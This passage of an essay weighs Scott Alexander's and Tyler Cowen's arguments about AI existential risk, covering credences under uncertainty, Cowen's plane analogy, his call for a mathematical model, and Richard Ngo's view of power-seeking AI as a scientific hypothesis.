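Alexander is right that ignorance alone can't make a danger improbable. He also says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a credence of 50%, but that number depends on how you divide up the possibilities. His 33% comes from thinking about the question, so it depends on the quality of his reasons, and Cowen's warning about long discussions applies to those reasons.

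He also passes over part of Cowen's case. Cowen asks whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so humanity faces radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI might help with the other dangers. He is comparing two uncertain futures, not simply saying that everything will be fine. He also supports alignment research and has helped to fund it.

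Even so, people can choose whether to develop AI, how fast, and how carefully. An unstable world does not justify skipping precautions that require little sacrifice.

Cowen later challenged people worried about AI to produce an "actual mathematical model" of the danger (*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, had already doubted that a formal model would help much, in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reposted. He wanted his own paper to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority. A model like Carlsmith's is easy to write down, but its inputs would still be guesses.

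Cowen's agnosticism also counts against some of his own optimism. He expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical new technology, he has no better basis for that forecast than the pessimists have for theirs.
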